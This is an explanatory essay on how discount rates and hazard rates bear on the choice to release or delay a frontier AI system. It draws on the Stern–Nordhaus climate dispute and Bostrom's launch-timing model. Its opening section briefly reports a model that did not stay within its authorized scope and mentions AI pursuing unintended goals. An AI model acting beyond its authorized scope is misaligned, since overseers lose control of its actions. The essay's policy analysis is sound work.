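# Discount rates and hazard rates in the decision to release or delay frontier AI

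## The decision to release or delay, and the formula that values it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Releasing one brings benefits soon, for instance in medicine and research, but carries some probability of catastrophe, because the system may pursue goals its developers never intended or someone may misuse it. Delaying release postpones the benefits and gives people time to make the system safer. The value of a postponed benefit depends on the discount rate, which is the rate at which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. It also depends on the hazard rate, because people may die, or humanity may go extinct, before the benefit arrives.

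The developer (or a government with authority over it) can release now, release after a delay, or never release. Late 2026 had a rough example of each. In November OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that nearly two months earlier it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not stay within its authorized scope as well as the company wanted. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic, a competitor, put off the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. Anthropic also moved early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so a delay can begin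 well before there is a model to release. GPT-6.1 Astra is an imperfect example of never releasing, because OpenAI in effect delayed by about two months and then released a close successor.

Whether to release at all and when to release are separate questions. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Even if operating today gives a longer expected life than never operating, the patient may do better to wait some months for a more skillful surgeon, provided the disease doesn't kill them first. Similarly, release may be better than permanent abstention without being best today, so a good case for waiting a year is not an argument for a permanent ban.

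### Discount factors, present value and the Ramsey formula

At a yearly discount rate r, a benefit t years away is worth its face value times the discount factor, e^(−rt). At 3 percent a year, the discount factor is 0.74 for a benefit ten years away and 0.22 for one fifty years away.

The present value of a stream of benefits is the sum of each year's benefit multiplied by its discount factor. For a constant benefit of 1 a year forever, the sum is 1/r. At 4 percent, a dollar a year forever is worth $25 today, because $25 in a bank account at 4 percent pays a dollar a year forever. At 1 percent, the same stream is worth $100.

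If the stream of benefits starts T years late, its present value is multiplied by e^(−rT). A five-year delay reduces the value by about 18 percent at a 4 percent rate and about 5 percent at a 1 percent rate. When the benefit is permanent and nothing else changes, this is the entire loss from delay.

Which rate to use depends on what one is counting. For money and goods, economists usually build the rate from the Ramsey formula:

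r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the consumption discount rate, the yearly rate at which future money or goods are marked down. Pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which well-being is discounted only because it comes later. The growth rate, g, is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η, the curvature of utility, measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer. With ρ at 1 percent, η at 1.5 and g at 2 percent, r is 4 percent. Three of those four percentage points come from expecting future people to be richer and so to benefit less from an extra dollar.

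The formula is named after Frank Ramsey, who asked in a 1928 paper how much a society should save. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, point out that the equation doesn't appear in that paper, although it governs the saving rule Ramsey worked out there (they write δ for ρ). Ramsey thought ρ should ideally be zero. He called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination, but he kept the term in his mathematics, partly because real savers have such a preference and market interest rates reflect it.

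If the calculation is in units of well-being, the right rate is ρ alone. The amount of well-being people enjoy already reflects their future wealth, so applying the 4 percent rate would discount the future twice for being richer.

### Hazard rates, and why they look like impatience

A hazard rate λ is the chance per unit of time that an event such as death or extinction happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month that lasts for a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.12, and the probability of the event within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is below 12 percent because the hazard in later months applies only if the event has not already happened.

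With a constant yearly hazard λ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−λt), and the average time until the event is 1/λ. Bostrom's figure for people alive today is 2.5 percent a year, which gives them an average of 40 more years of life and a 78 percent chance of surviving the next ten. Extinction hazards are usually much lower. At 0.1 percent a year, the background rate that Beard and Kaczmarek cite from the Stern Review on climate change, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century.

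Now take a constant flow of well-being u that continues as long as the people concerned survive. Its expected present value follows in two lines:

weight on year t = (chance of survival) × (discount factor) = e^(−λt) × e^(−ρt) = e^(−(ρ+λ)t)

value of the whole stream = ∫ u e^(−(ρ+λ)t) dt = u/(ρ+λ)

The value of the stream depends only on the sum ρ + λ. With no time preference and a 2 percent hazard, it is worth 50 years of well-being, and it is worth the same with a 2 percent time preference and no hazard. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), which compares models of waiting from biology, economics and machine learning, treats impatience and hazard as two contributions to a single discount rate.

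The hazard rate and ρ work the same way in the arithmetic, which can mislead. The hazard is an empirical quantity that people can estimate badly and can sometimes change, whereas ρ expresses a preference or a moral judgment. Tannira and Bettencourt also note that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those measured in humans and animals, so mortality does not explain most of the impatience that researchers observe.

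Beard and Kaczmarek allow only the background hazard in the discount rate, meaning the hazard from all causes other than the decision at hand. If an action could itself cause extinction, the decision-maker has to count that possibility, including all the well-being that would be lost, against the action. Including it in the discount rate instead would make the future look less valuable because the action endangers it. The model below therefore keeps the danger of release separate from the background hazards.

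### Whether to release at all

In this model, people enjoy well-being at a rate of u0 a year before release and u1 a year after a successful release. The background hazard is λ0 before release and λ1 after success, and λ1 is lower than λ0 if the system helps cure diseases or prevent wars. Release itself causes a catastrophe with probability p, and a catastrophe ends everything of value.

A common distinction separates state risk, which accrues with time spent in a situation, from transition risk, which people incur by moving to a new one. The hazards λ0 and λ1 are state risks, and p is a transition risk. Setting the value after a catastrophe to zero is consistent with how *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) defines an existential catastrophe, as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to roughly nothing.

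The meaning of λ0 depends on whose well-being counts. A person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever is chosen. Bostrom adopts such a view, so his λ0 is the ordinary human mortality rate, a few percent a year. Someone who cares about all future generations would instead use the hazard of human extinction, which may be far smaller, and the same formula can then give enormously different results.

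By the formula for a constant stream, never releasing is worth u0/(ρ+λ0). Releasing now is worth (1 − p) × u1/(ρ+λ1), the chance of success times the value of success. Release now beats never when the second expression is larger, and rearranging gives

p < 1 − (u0/u1) × (ρ+λ1)/(ρ+λ0)

The ratio u0/u1 is the quality of life before release divided by the quality after it. The other ratio does the same for the discounted length of each kind of life. Their product is the value of the status quo as a share of the value of success, so if the status quo is worth a third as much as success, release passes the test at any catastrophe probability below two thirds. In Bostrom's simplest case, which has no discounting and no change in quality of life, life expectancy rises from 40 years to 1,400 and the limit is about 97 percent.

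This high limit comes from comparing only two options, launching now and never launching, so it should not be read as a recommendation to launch at 90 percent risk. Most of the dispute over AI releases concerns a third option, launching later.

### When to stop waiting

Suppose safety work during a delay lowers p, the probability of catastrophe at release, at a proportional yearly rate s. After T years, p is p0 × e^(−sT), where p0 is the probability today. With s at 10 percent, a risk of 30 percent falls to about 27 percent after one year and 11 percent after ten.

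The value of releasing after T years has two parts, the well-being people enjoy during the wait and the prize at the end of it:

V(T) = u0 × [1 − e^(−(ρ+λ0)T)]/(ρ+λ0) + e^(−(ρ+λ0)T) × (1 − p0 e^(−sT)) × u1/(ρ+λ1)

One can find the best T by setting the derivative to zero, but it is easier to see what is going on by asking whether a little more waiting pays. Write W for the value of a successful release, u1/(ρ+λ1). Over a short extra wait, people gain present-day well-being at a rate of u0. They also gain s × p × W, since the chance of losing the prize falls by s × p a year. Against that, the expected prize (1 − p) × W loses value at the rate ρ + λ0, because people are impatient for it and because some of them (or all of them) may not live to see it. Waiting stops paying when the two sides balance:

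u0 + s × p × W = (ρ+λ0) × (1 − p) × W

Dividing by W and solving for p gives the risk level at which to release:

p* = [(ρ+λ0) − (u0/u1)(ρ+λ1)] / (ρ+λ0+s)

Waiting is better if the risk is above p*, and releasing is better if it is at or below p*. The first term of the numerator, ρ + λ0, is the yearly rate at which the prize loses value while people wait for it. The term subtracted from it is what they enjoy each year in the meantime, as a fraction of the prize. The numerator is therefore the net yearly loss from waiting for a prize that is certain. The denominator adds the rate of safety progress, so faster progress lowers the risk that a decision-maker should accept. If today's risk p0 is above p*, the best delay is (1/s) × ln(p0/p*) years. If the numerator is zero or negative, it is best never to release, because even a perfectly safe release would not improve on the status quo.

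Appendix C of Bostrom's paper has the same structure. He writes q0 and q1 for quality of life, m0 and m1 for the hazards, and r for safety progress (which is confusing next to the Ramsey formula). Substituting the symbols reduces his threshold to p*.

The threshold p* equals the limit for "now rather than never" multiplied by (ρ+λ0)/(ρ+λ0+s). When s is zero, the two thresholds are equal, because waiting does not improve safety and the only sensible options are to release now or never. If safety work achieves anything, s is positive and p* is the lower threshold. At risks between the two, releasing today is better than never releasing but worse than releasing later.

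That band can be wide. Take ρ = 1 percent, λ0 = 2 percent, λ1 = 1 percent, s = 10 percent, and life after release twice as good as life before it. (These are round numbers for illustration and nobody's estimates.) Release now beats never at any risk below 67 percent, but waiting pays at any risk above 15 percent. Starting from a risk of 30 percent, the options compare as follows, with values in years of present-day well-being:

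| Release | Catastrophe probability at release | Expected present value |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 70.0 |
| After 5 years | 18% | 75.1 |
| After 6.7 years (the best delay) | 15% | 75.3 |
| After 10 years | 11% | 74.5 |
| After 20 years | 4% | 67.7 |
| Never | – | 33.3 |

The value is nearly the same for any delay between five and ten years, so missing the best date by a couple of years loses little of it here. Releasing immediately gives up about 7 percent of the maximum attainable value, and never releasing gives up more than half. A delay of 20 years is worse than no delay, even though it makes the release far safer.

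Tannira and Bettencourt's general rule is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and to act when the two are equal. In the example, the discount rate during the wait is ρ + λ0, or 3 percent. When the risk is 30 percent, safety work raises the 70 percent chance of success at a proportional rate of about 4.3 percent a year. Ordinary life during the wait adds something like a dividend of 1.4 percent of the expected prize. The total of 5.7 percent exceeds the discount rate, so waiting is better. Once the risk has fallen to 15 percent, safety work adds only 1.8 percent a year and the dividend is 1.2 percent. The total then equals the discount rate, so waiting no longer has an advantage.

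The same balance gives the break-even risk reduction, which is how much a delay must lower the probability of catastrophe to be worthwhile. For a one-year delay starting from a 30 percent probability, it is about 1.1 percentage points. This is perhaps the more usable number, because a developer can ask whether a year of specific work is likely to cut the risk by that much, without assuming that progress continues at a steady rate afterwards.

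Of the inputs, s is probably the least well known. Gan observes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. In his own scenario, which he fits to the judgments of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, a lab that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the hazard every 2.9 months. In the present model, that means an s of about 2.9 a year, nearly thirty times the value in the example. With everything else unchanged, p* would drop to 0.7 percent and the best delay would be around 16 months. If s were only 1 percent, p* would be 50 percent and it would be best to release at once. As s rises, the recommended delay therefore goes from zero to nearly seven years and back down to 16 months, so choosing a discount rate does not remove the need to know how fast safety work proceeds.

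### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a single decision-maker, so nobody has the system while that decision-maker waits, but actual developers have rivals. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to 12 months. A company in that position can't gain 6.7 years of safety by holding back on its own. Gan treats the rival as a deadline, which in his scenario allows about a year of delay.

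Other models also change the payoffs. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), on the release of models whose weights anyone can download, values the benefits as the same kind of discounted stream but subtracts the harm that builds up before release, while adversaries can gain access. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a social planner who maximizes everyone's welfare sets the deployment threshold without competitive pressure. By contrast, a competing developer that thinks a rival's safeguards are worse than its own becomes more willing to move first as the feared catastrophe gets larger. λ0 could include part of this effect, since people face the hazard of someone else's reckless release while a careful developer waits. But λ0 would then depend on how rivals respond to the delay, and the model takes it as given.

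The model also assumes that nobody learns anything during the wait. Its risk falls along a schedule known from the start, while a real delay would include tests, which might show that the system is more dangerous than its developers had thought. Bostrom works out a version in which the initial risk could be anything from 1 to 99 percent and the system is tested each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it doesn't, which does better than any fixed launch date. The formula for p* leaves out the value of this information, so to that extent it understates the value of a delay, at least for a developer who would act on bad results.

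Finally, p is the probability of losing everything. Many of the disasters that people fear from AI would kill many people but not everyone. Bostrom suggests reading p in such cases as the expected fraction of the population that dies, so that a 30 percent chance of losing a fifth of humanity enters as 6 percent. In the example above, that is low enough to favor immediate release. The substitution assumes that the survivors enjoy the full benefits of the technology, which seems optimistic after a disaster on that scale. It also treats a 6 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 6 percent of people. That may be acceptable to someone who counts only the people now alive, and counts them equally, but not to anyone who also cares about later generations, because survivors can have descendants.

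## The Stern–Nordhaus dispute over discount rates

The best-known argument about these quantities took place among climate economists. In 2006 the British government published the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change, which it had commissioned from the economist Nicholas Stern. Stern called for deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, starting almost immediately. William Nordhaus, who had studied the economics of climate change for more than three decades, favored modest cuts at first and deeper ones later. They also disagreed about damages and costs, but most of the difference between their recommendations came from the discount rate.

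### What each side assumed and recommended

*A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (Weitzman 2007) reports that Stern set ρ at 0.1 percent a year, η at 1 and g at 1.3 percent. With these values, the Ramsey formula gives a consumption discount rate of 1.4 percent. For Nordhaus's 2007 model, economists usually quote a ρ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2, which give a rate of 5.5 percent if growth is 2 percent. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues 2018) puts Nordhaus's long-term rate at 4.5 percent, which the same ρ and η give if growth slows to 1.5 percent. Weitzman guessed that most of his fellow economists would accept 2 for all three inputs, which gives a rate of 6 percent.

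| | ρ | η | g | r | Value today of $100 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $24.66 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $0.41 |
| Weitzman's guess at the mainstream | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | $0.25 |

Nordhaus's discount rate is 4.1 percentage points higher than Stern's, so Stern would pay about 60 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same damage a century from now. Only 1.4 of those points come from pure time preference, and the other 2.7 come from the growth term, ηg.

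Stern wanted to stabilize greenhouse gases at the equivalent of about 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, when the level was already about 430. Emissions would have to fall by about 3 percent a year, which he estimated would cost 1 percent of world GDP annually. Nordhaus thought it fairer and more efficient to invest first in machines, buildings and skills, and to spend some of the resulting wealth on addressing climate change later. In his models, controls on carbon began gently and tightened over the decades.

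Weitzman boiled the choice down to one calculation. Suppose the world can give up 1 percent of GDP now to avoid losing 5 percent of GDP a century from now. The later loss is larger in dollars because the economy will have grown, but discounting shrinks it, so the ratio of benefit to cost is

5 × e^(100 × (g − r))

With Stern's numbers the benefit-cost ratio is 4.5, and the investment is clearly worthwhile. The ratio is about 0.1 with Weitzman's 2 percent growth and 6 percent discount rate, and 0.15 with Nordhaus's numbers. When η is 1, r − g equals ρ whatever the growth rate, because growth makes the future loss bigger but also makes future people richer, and the two effects cancel. Stern chose an η of 1 and a ρ near zero, so a given share of GDP is worth almost the same at any date.

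*Accounting for well-being* (Dasgupta 2006) tests the effect of ρ more cleanly by changing it inside a single climate model, using figures that Nordhaus supplied. Nordhaus then used a ρ that fell from 3 percent to about 1 percent over 300 years, and an η of 1, the same as Stern's. His model put the harm from an extra ton of carbon at about $13, against about $310 in the Stern Review. With Stern's ρ, the same model gave about $150. The change in ρ alone raised the estimate more than elevenfold, and other differences between the models accounted for the remaining factor of two. A more pessimistic worst case then raised the figure to $400, so assumptions about disaster also mattered a good deal.

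### The prescriptive argument

Stern's approach is prescriptive. He asked what weight people ought to give to later generations and, like Ramsey, started from equal weight. He departed from it only to allow for the chance that humanity might go extinct, using a ρ of 0.1 percent. At that rate, the well-being of someone living a century from now counts for 90 percent of the same well-being today, compared with 22 percent at a ρ of 1.5 percent. The economist William Cline had made the same kind of argument in 1992, with a ρ of zero and a discount rate of 1.5 percent. He also recommended aggressive action, and Nordhaus opposed him too.

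In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) replied that Stern's conclusions depended decisively on combining a near-zero time discount rate with a particular utility function. Weitzman objected partly because he thought economists should distinguish their own preferences from the public's when choosing a discount rate. He called Stern's position paternalistic because it set aside the impatience people show when they save and invest.

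That complaint doesn't show that impartiality is wrong. *Ethics of the discount rate in the Stern Review* challenges impartiality more directly, using agent-relative ethics, which it traces to David Hume. On this view, people may have stronger obligations to those close to them than to strangers, as parents do to their own children. A unit of well-being for a distant generation could then count for less than a unit for people alive today. A positive ρ could therefore come from a moral judgment rather than from selfishness, a failure of imagination, or copying the market.

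This is probably the best reply to Stern, but it does not support a constant yearly discount rate. Concern for one's descendants may fade over a few generations, but it is hard to see why a stranger born in 500 years should count for much less than one born in 400. The argument also gives no reason to discount the later years of people who are already alive. In a decision about AI, it could reduce the weight on unborn generations while leaving a medical advance in 2040 at full value for people alive now who would receive it.

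Dasgupta accepted Stern's ρ but objected to his η. He pointed out that treating generations equally is strongly egalitarian, while an η of 1 implies fairly little concern about inequality between rich and poor people. Together, these choices imply that people today should make huge sacrifices for descendants who will probably be much richer.

To see how huge, suppose that all growth comes from saving. An economy that saves a share s of its income at a return r then grows at a rate g = s × r. Putting this into the Ramsey formula and solving for s gives an expression that also appears in Weitzman's review:

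s = (r − ρ) / (ηr)

At a 4 percent return, Stern's ρ and η imply saving 97.5 percent of income, when the actual rate in Britain was about 15 percent. Dasgupta considered this absurd enough to reject the pair of values. Raising ρ to 1.5 percent and leaving η at 1 lowers the figure only to 62.5 percent, whereas raising η to 3 and leaving ρ at 0.1 percent lowers it to 32.5 percent. The change in η has the larger effect, so one can avoid the extreme result while keeping the low ρ that treats generations impartially.

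The 97.5 percent figure depends on a very simple model of the economy. If new technology will make people richer anyway, they have less reason to save, and in most models the return falls as capital accumulates, which lowers the best saving rate further. The objection still counts somewhat against Stern, because someone who defends a pair of parameter values on ethical grounds has to accept what they imply outside climate policy. It counts much less against a low ρ on its own.

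### The descriptive argument

Nordhaus takes a descriptive approach, in which the discount rate should match the returns people actually earn and the saving they actually do. The main reason is opportunity cost. At a return of 5.5 percent, 41 cents invested today grows to $100 in a century. If preventing $100 of damage a century from now costs more than 41 cents today, future people would be better off with the investment. This argument holds however much anyone cares about future people, and it doesn't require impatience. It also explains how Nordhaus could take climate change seriously and still want to spend little on it at first.

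Market evidence fixes r but leaves ρ and η open. Weitzman gets his 6 percent with a ρ of 2 percent and an η of 2, but he also considers a ρ of 1 percent with an η of 2.5, or a ρ of zero with an η of 3, reasonable. All three pairs give 6 percent at 2 percent growth. Nordhaus's earlier values, a ρ of 3 percent and an η of 1, give 5 percent at that growth rate, close to the 5.5 percent from his later ones. The choice of pair hardly matters for climate damage measured in dollars. But a calculation in units of well-being uses ρ alone, and the market evidence is compatible with both full impartiality and considerable impatience.

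There is also no single market return to match. Weitzman puts the real return on short-term US government debt at about 1 percent and the return on shares at about 7 percent. $100 of damage in a century is worth $37 today at the first rate and nine cents at the second, a wider gap than the one between Stern and Nordhaus. The appropriate rate depends on whether a project pays off mainly when the economy is doing well, as shares do, or regardless of how the economy is doing. Most climate modelers assumed the first when they set damages as a fixed fraction of output. Weitzman thought that damage to farmland, coasts and natural habitats might be much less closely linked to the general economy, in which case market returns could justify a rate near Stern's.

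He also tried to recover ρ and η from observed returns. The standard formulas for safe and risky assets gave a ρ of 151 percent a year and an η of 150, values unusable in a climate model. Economists have long known that these formulas fit asset returns badly but haven't agreed on why. So a descriptive economist also has to judge which observations to match.

The more basic objection to the descriptive argument is that the investment must reach the people who suffer the damage and be able to make up for it. Someone could in principle set aside the 41 cents, but governments that decline to cut emissions don't usually set up a fund for people living in 2107. Even a large fund may be poor compensation for the loss of a species or a coastline. Weitzman doubted Stern's numbers but accepted that market behavior may be weak evidence of how much weight one's great-grandchildren should get. People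 not yet born can't take part in markets, and investors mostly make choices about their own lives and families.

### Weitzman's catastrophe insurance

Weitzman thought both sides focused too much on the middle of the range of outcomes. He said the discount rate is all-important in the standard analysis, which treats climate policy as a way of smoothing consumption, with a fairly rich generation giving something up so that a richer one loses a little less. He proposed treating climate policy as insurance against a small chance of ruin.

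The climate projections of 2007 gave an average warming of 2.8°C over the following century, with a roughly 3 percent chance of more than 6°C. The planet had not been that hot for tens of millions of years, so nobody could estimate the damage from experience. This makes g in the Ramsey formula uncertain, and its worst possible values are very bad. In those outcomes, an extra unit of consumption is extremely valuable because people would have so little.

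If growth follows a normal distribution with a known average and spread, the probability of bad outcomes falls quickly as they get worse. The expected value of passing one extra guaranteed unit of consumption to the future is therefore finite. But if people have to estimate the average and spread from limited data, the distribution has thicker tails, so extreme outcomes are still improbable but their probabilities fall more slowly. In Weitzman's model, they fall too slowly to offset the rising value of the extra unit as outcomes worsen, so its expected value is infinite. He argued that this effect could in principle outweigh the discounting of the far future.

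An infinite value can't be used to set a budget, because taken literally it would justify giving up almost everything today to guarantee the future a tiny amount. The value is infinite because the model puts no limit on how much an extra unit of consumption can be worth to people with almost nothing. Weitzman accepted that the strength of this effect in practice depends on what else people know about the worst outcomes. I think most readers of his paper would still accept the weaker lesson that a calculation based on average damage can miss most of what is at stake.

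Weitzman recommended more moderate policies than his mathematics suggested. He wanted emissions cuts to increase steadily for a decade or two while scientists looked for early signs of runaway warming and governments planned emergency responses. If it turned out that warnings would come too late, or that nothing could be done once they came, he thought governments should make drastic cuts without further delay. He accepted that Stern might prove right for the wrong reasons, and he also argued that uncertainty about the discount rate favors using lower rates over long periods.

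### What experts recommend

Drupp and colleagues surveyed more than 200 academics who had published on social discounting. They asked what rate to apply to public projects over more than 100 years, after accounting for the risk in each project's benefits. The median answer was 2 percent, the mean was 2.3 percent, and answers ranged from 0 to 10 percent. More than three quarters found 2 percent acceptable, and 92 percent were comfortable with a rate between 1 and 3 percent. Weitzman had earlier surveyed more than 2,000 economists, whose answers ranged from −3 to 27 percent, with a median of 3 percent.

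The newer median is much closer to Stern's 1.4 percent than to Nordhaus's rate, but it doesn't quite vindicate Stern. The question was about a risk-free rate, whereas Nordhaus's rate is closer to the return on ordinary, risky capital. The apparent agreement also still allows very different valuations, since $100 of damage a century from now is worth $37 today at 1 percent and $5 at 3 percent.

The experts disagreed more about pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the mean was 1.1 percent. Drupp and colleagues therefore rejected the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's claim of broad agreement on a value of zero or nearly zero. Most respondents wanted both ethics and market evidence to inform the discount rate, with more weight on ethics. Most also recommended rates that differed from those the simple Ramsey formula would give with their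 own ρ, η and g, often because of uncertainty or to account for things without a market price. For an AI decision measured in well-being, the disagreement about ρ is more relevant than the agreement on 2 percent.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Climate policy costs money now for gains that come mostly decades later, so a few percentage points in the discount rate matter a lot. They matter less for a catastrophe from releasing an AI system, which might come within a few years. Over five years, Stern's rate reduces the value of $100 of damage to $93 and Nordhaus's reduces it to $76, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1, compared with 60 to 1 over a century.

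The difference is even smaller when the loss is in lives and well-being. Most of Nordhaus's 5.5 percent is ηg, which applies to dollars, not lives. Growth can even raise the amount people will pay to protect a life. If we discount by ρ alone, an event five years away keeps 99.5 percent of its weight with Stern's value and 93 percent with Nordhaus's.

Discounting has a far larger effect on what extinction would take away afterwards. Suppose the population and the average quality of life stay constant, and people now alive die at Bostrom's 2.5 percent a year. Without a catastrophe, the discounted well-being of people now alive is 1/(ρ + 0.025), in years of humanity's present well-being. The discounted well-being of everyone, including later generations, is 1/ρ. Extinction today would destroy all of it:

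| ρ | Loss to people now alive | Loss including later generations | Second loss divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Stern) | 38 years | 1,000 years | 26 |
| 0.5% (median in Drupp and colleagues) | 33 years | 200 years | 6 |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 25 years | 67 years | 2.7 |
| 2% (Weitzman's guess) | 22 years | 50 years | 2.3 |

Replacing Stern's ρ with Nordhaus's reduces the loss to people now alive by about a third and the total loss by 93 percent. With Stern's value, extinction is 26 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive would be on their own, but with Nordhaus's it is less than three times as bad. Someone with a person-affecting view needs only the first column of losses, where the choice of ρ makes a fairly modest difference.

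Cutting the probability of extinction by one percentage point is worth ten years of humanity's present well-being with Stern's ρ and eight months with Nordhaus's. In Weitzman's climate calculation, switching from Stern's numbers to Nordhaus's turned a good investment into a bad one. An AI developer using Nordhaus's ρ would have much less reason to give up benefits for that one-point reduction than a developer using Stern's. But eight months of well-being for the whole world is still a great deal, so the developer would have reason to give up substantial benefits for it.

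The opportunity-cost argument applies only partly to AI release decisions. A company can reasonably use a market rate to value the revenue it loses by delaying a release, because it could have invested that money. But no investment can compensate people for extinction, since nobody would be left to receive the proceeds. A 7 percent return on shares therefore doesn't settle how much the future should count when weighing that loss.

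Weitzman's insurance argument transfers better, but his advice about timing needs care. He could recommend waiting for more information before making drastic emissions cuts because he thought there might be time to react to bad news. Someone could make a similar case for releasing an AI system gradually and watching for trouble, but that case depends on warning signs appearing while people can still withdraw or contain the system. Otherwise, keeping the option to react requires gathering the information before release.

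## Pure time preference and the best launch date

The choice of ρ only modestly changes what people now alive would lose through extinction. It has a much larger effect on how much risk they should accept for a very long life, because most of the extra years would come centuries from now. In Bostrom's model, a higher ρ sometimes postpones the best launch date and sometimes brings it forward, depending on whether superintelligence mainly makes life longer or mainly makes it better.

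### Where the 97 percent limit comes from

The limit depends on two estimates of the remaining lifespan of people alive today. Bostrom's estimate of 40 years without superintelligence is roughly global life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age, a little over 30. His estimate of 1,400 years with superintelligence assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year.

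Suppose a launch today kills everyone with probability p. Life expectancy is then (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than the 40 years people would have without superintelligence whenever p is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 percent. The limit is so high because 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

This calculation gives a year of life in the year 3000 the same weight as next year. With discounting, and with the quality of life unchanged, the limit for "now rather than never" is

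1 − (ρ+λ1)/(ρ+λ0)

where λ0 is 2.5 percent and λ1 is 0.07 percent. Bostrom treats 1.5, 3 and 5 percent as low, medium and high values of ρ. The figures below are arithmetic from his formula, with lifespans in discounted years:

| ρ | Life without superintelligence | Life with it | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 1.5% | 25 | 64 | 61% |
| 3% | 18 | 33 | 44% |
| 5% | 13 | 20 | 32% |

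His tables of launch dates agree with these limits. For example, when safety work achieves nothing and ρ is 3 percent, the best choice is to launch at once if the risk is 20 percent and never if it is 50 percent.

His "low" rate of 1.5 percent is the one Nordhaus used, and it is three times the median that Drupp and colleagues found among experts on discounting. The limit is 81 percent at that median of 0.5 percent and 93 percent at Stern's 0.1 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore requires a rate of zero for more than a thousand years.

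Discounting also makes the exact length of an extended life almost irrelevant. At a 3 percent discount rate, living forever would be worth only nine discounted months more than living for 1,400 years.

### Why discounting can delay the launch or hasten it

The best launch date also depends on safety progress, which Bostrom states as the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year. If the share is 10 percent, the continuous rate s is slightly higher, at 10.5 percent. When life after launch is longer but no better, the launch threshold from the basic model simplifies to

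p* = (λ0 − λ1)/(ρ + λ0 + s)

Without discounting, p* is 18.6 percent. A risk that starts at 50 percent takes 9.4 years to fall to that level, so that is the best delay. At a ρ of 3 percent, p* drops to 15.1 percent and the best delay rises to 11.3 years. Because ρ is constant, a planner who picks that date will still agree with it when it arrives, which isn't true of every way of discounting.

Discounting causes delay here because the potential gains from a launch come later than the potential losses. A successful launch adds years to people's lives, most of them far in the future, while a failed launch takes away the next few decades. A higher ρ shrinks the distant gain more than the near loss, so an impatient person waits longer for a safer launch.

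Now suppose life after launch is also twice as good. Without discounting, the best delay is 9.2 years, almost the same as before. But a 3 percent discount rate shortens it to 6.7 years. In this case a successful launch improves the next year as well as the distant future, and an impatient person dislikes waiting for the improvement.

The table compares the best delays, in years, for an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year and an initial risk of 80 percent that falls by 1 percent a year. Figures with asterisks are calculated from his formula, and the rest come from his tables.

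| ρ | 50% risk, 10% progress, life no better | 50% risk, 10% progress, life twice as good | 80% risk, 1% progress, life no better | 80% risk, 1% progress, life twice as good | 80% risk, 1% progress, life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 | 9.2* | 14.3 | 12.9* | 11.7* |
| 1.5% | 10.4 | 7.7 | 49.7 | 21.9 | 4.1* |
| 3% | 11.3 | 6.7 | 75.8 | 27.1 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 5.7 | 102.5 | 31.4 | 0* |

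With fast safety progress, making life twice as good is enough to reverse the effect of ρ. With slow progress it isn't, but making life ten times as good is. Bostrom says only that the difference in quality must be large enough. The exact switching point follows from his formula, and one can find it without calculus by rewriting the general threshold as

p* = [ρ × (1 − u0/u1) + (λ0+s) × p*₀] / (ρ + λ0 + s)

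Here p*₀ is the threshold without discounting, and p* is a weighted average of two levels of risk. The first, 1 − u0/u1, is the most an extremely impatient person would accept, because such a person cares only about well-being right now, which a launch changes from u0 to an expected (1 − p) × u1. The second, p*₀, is the most a perfectly patient person would accept. As ρ rises, the weight shifts from the second to the first.

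If a launch makes life no better, the impatient person gains nothing from it and accepts no risk, so raising ρ lowers the acceptable risk p* and lengthens the delay. If life becomes twice as good, the impatient person accepts a risk of up to 50 percent, and the effect of raising ρ depends on the rate of safety progress. At 10 percent progress, the patient person accepts a risk of only 19 percent, so raising ρ brings the launch forward. At 1 percent, waiting reduces the risk so little that the patient person accepts 70 percent, and raising ρ again causes delay.

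The effect of ρ changes sign where the two limits are equal:

1 − u0/u1 = (λ0 − (u0/u1) × λ1)/(λ0 + s)

Solving for the ratio of qualities gives

u1/u0 = 1 + (λ0 − λ1)/s

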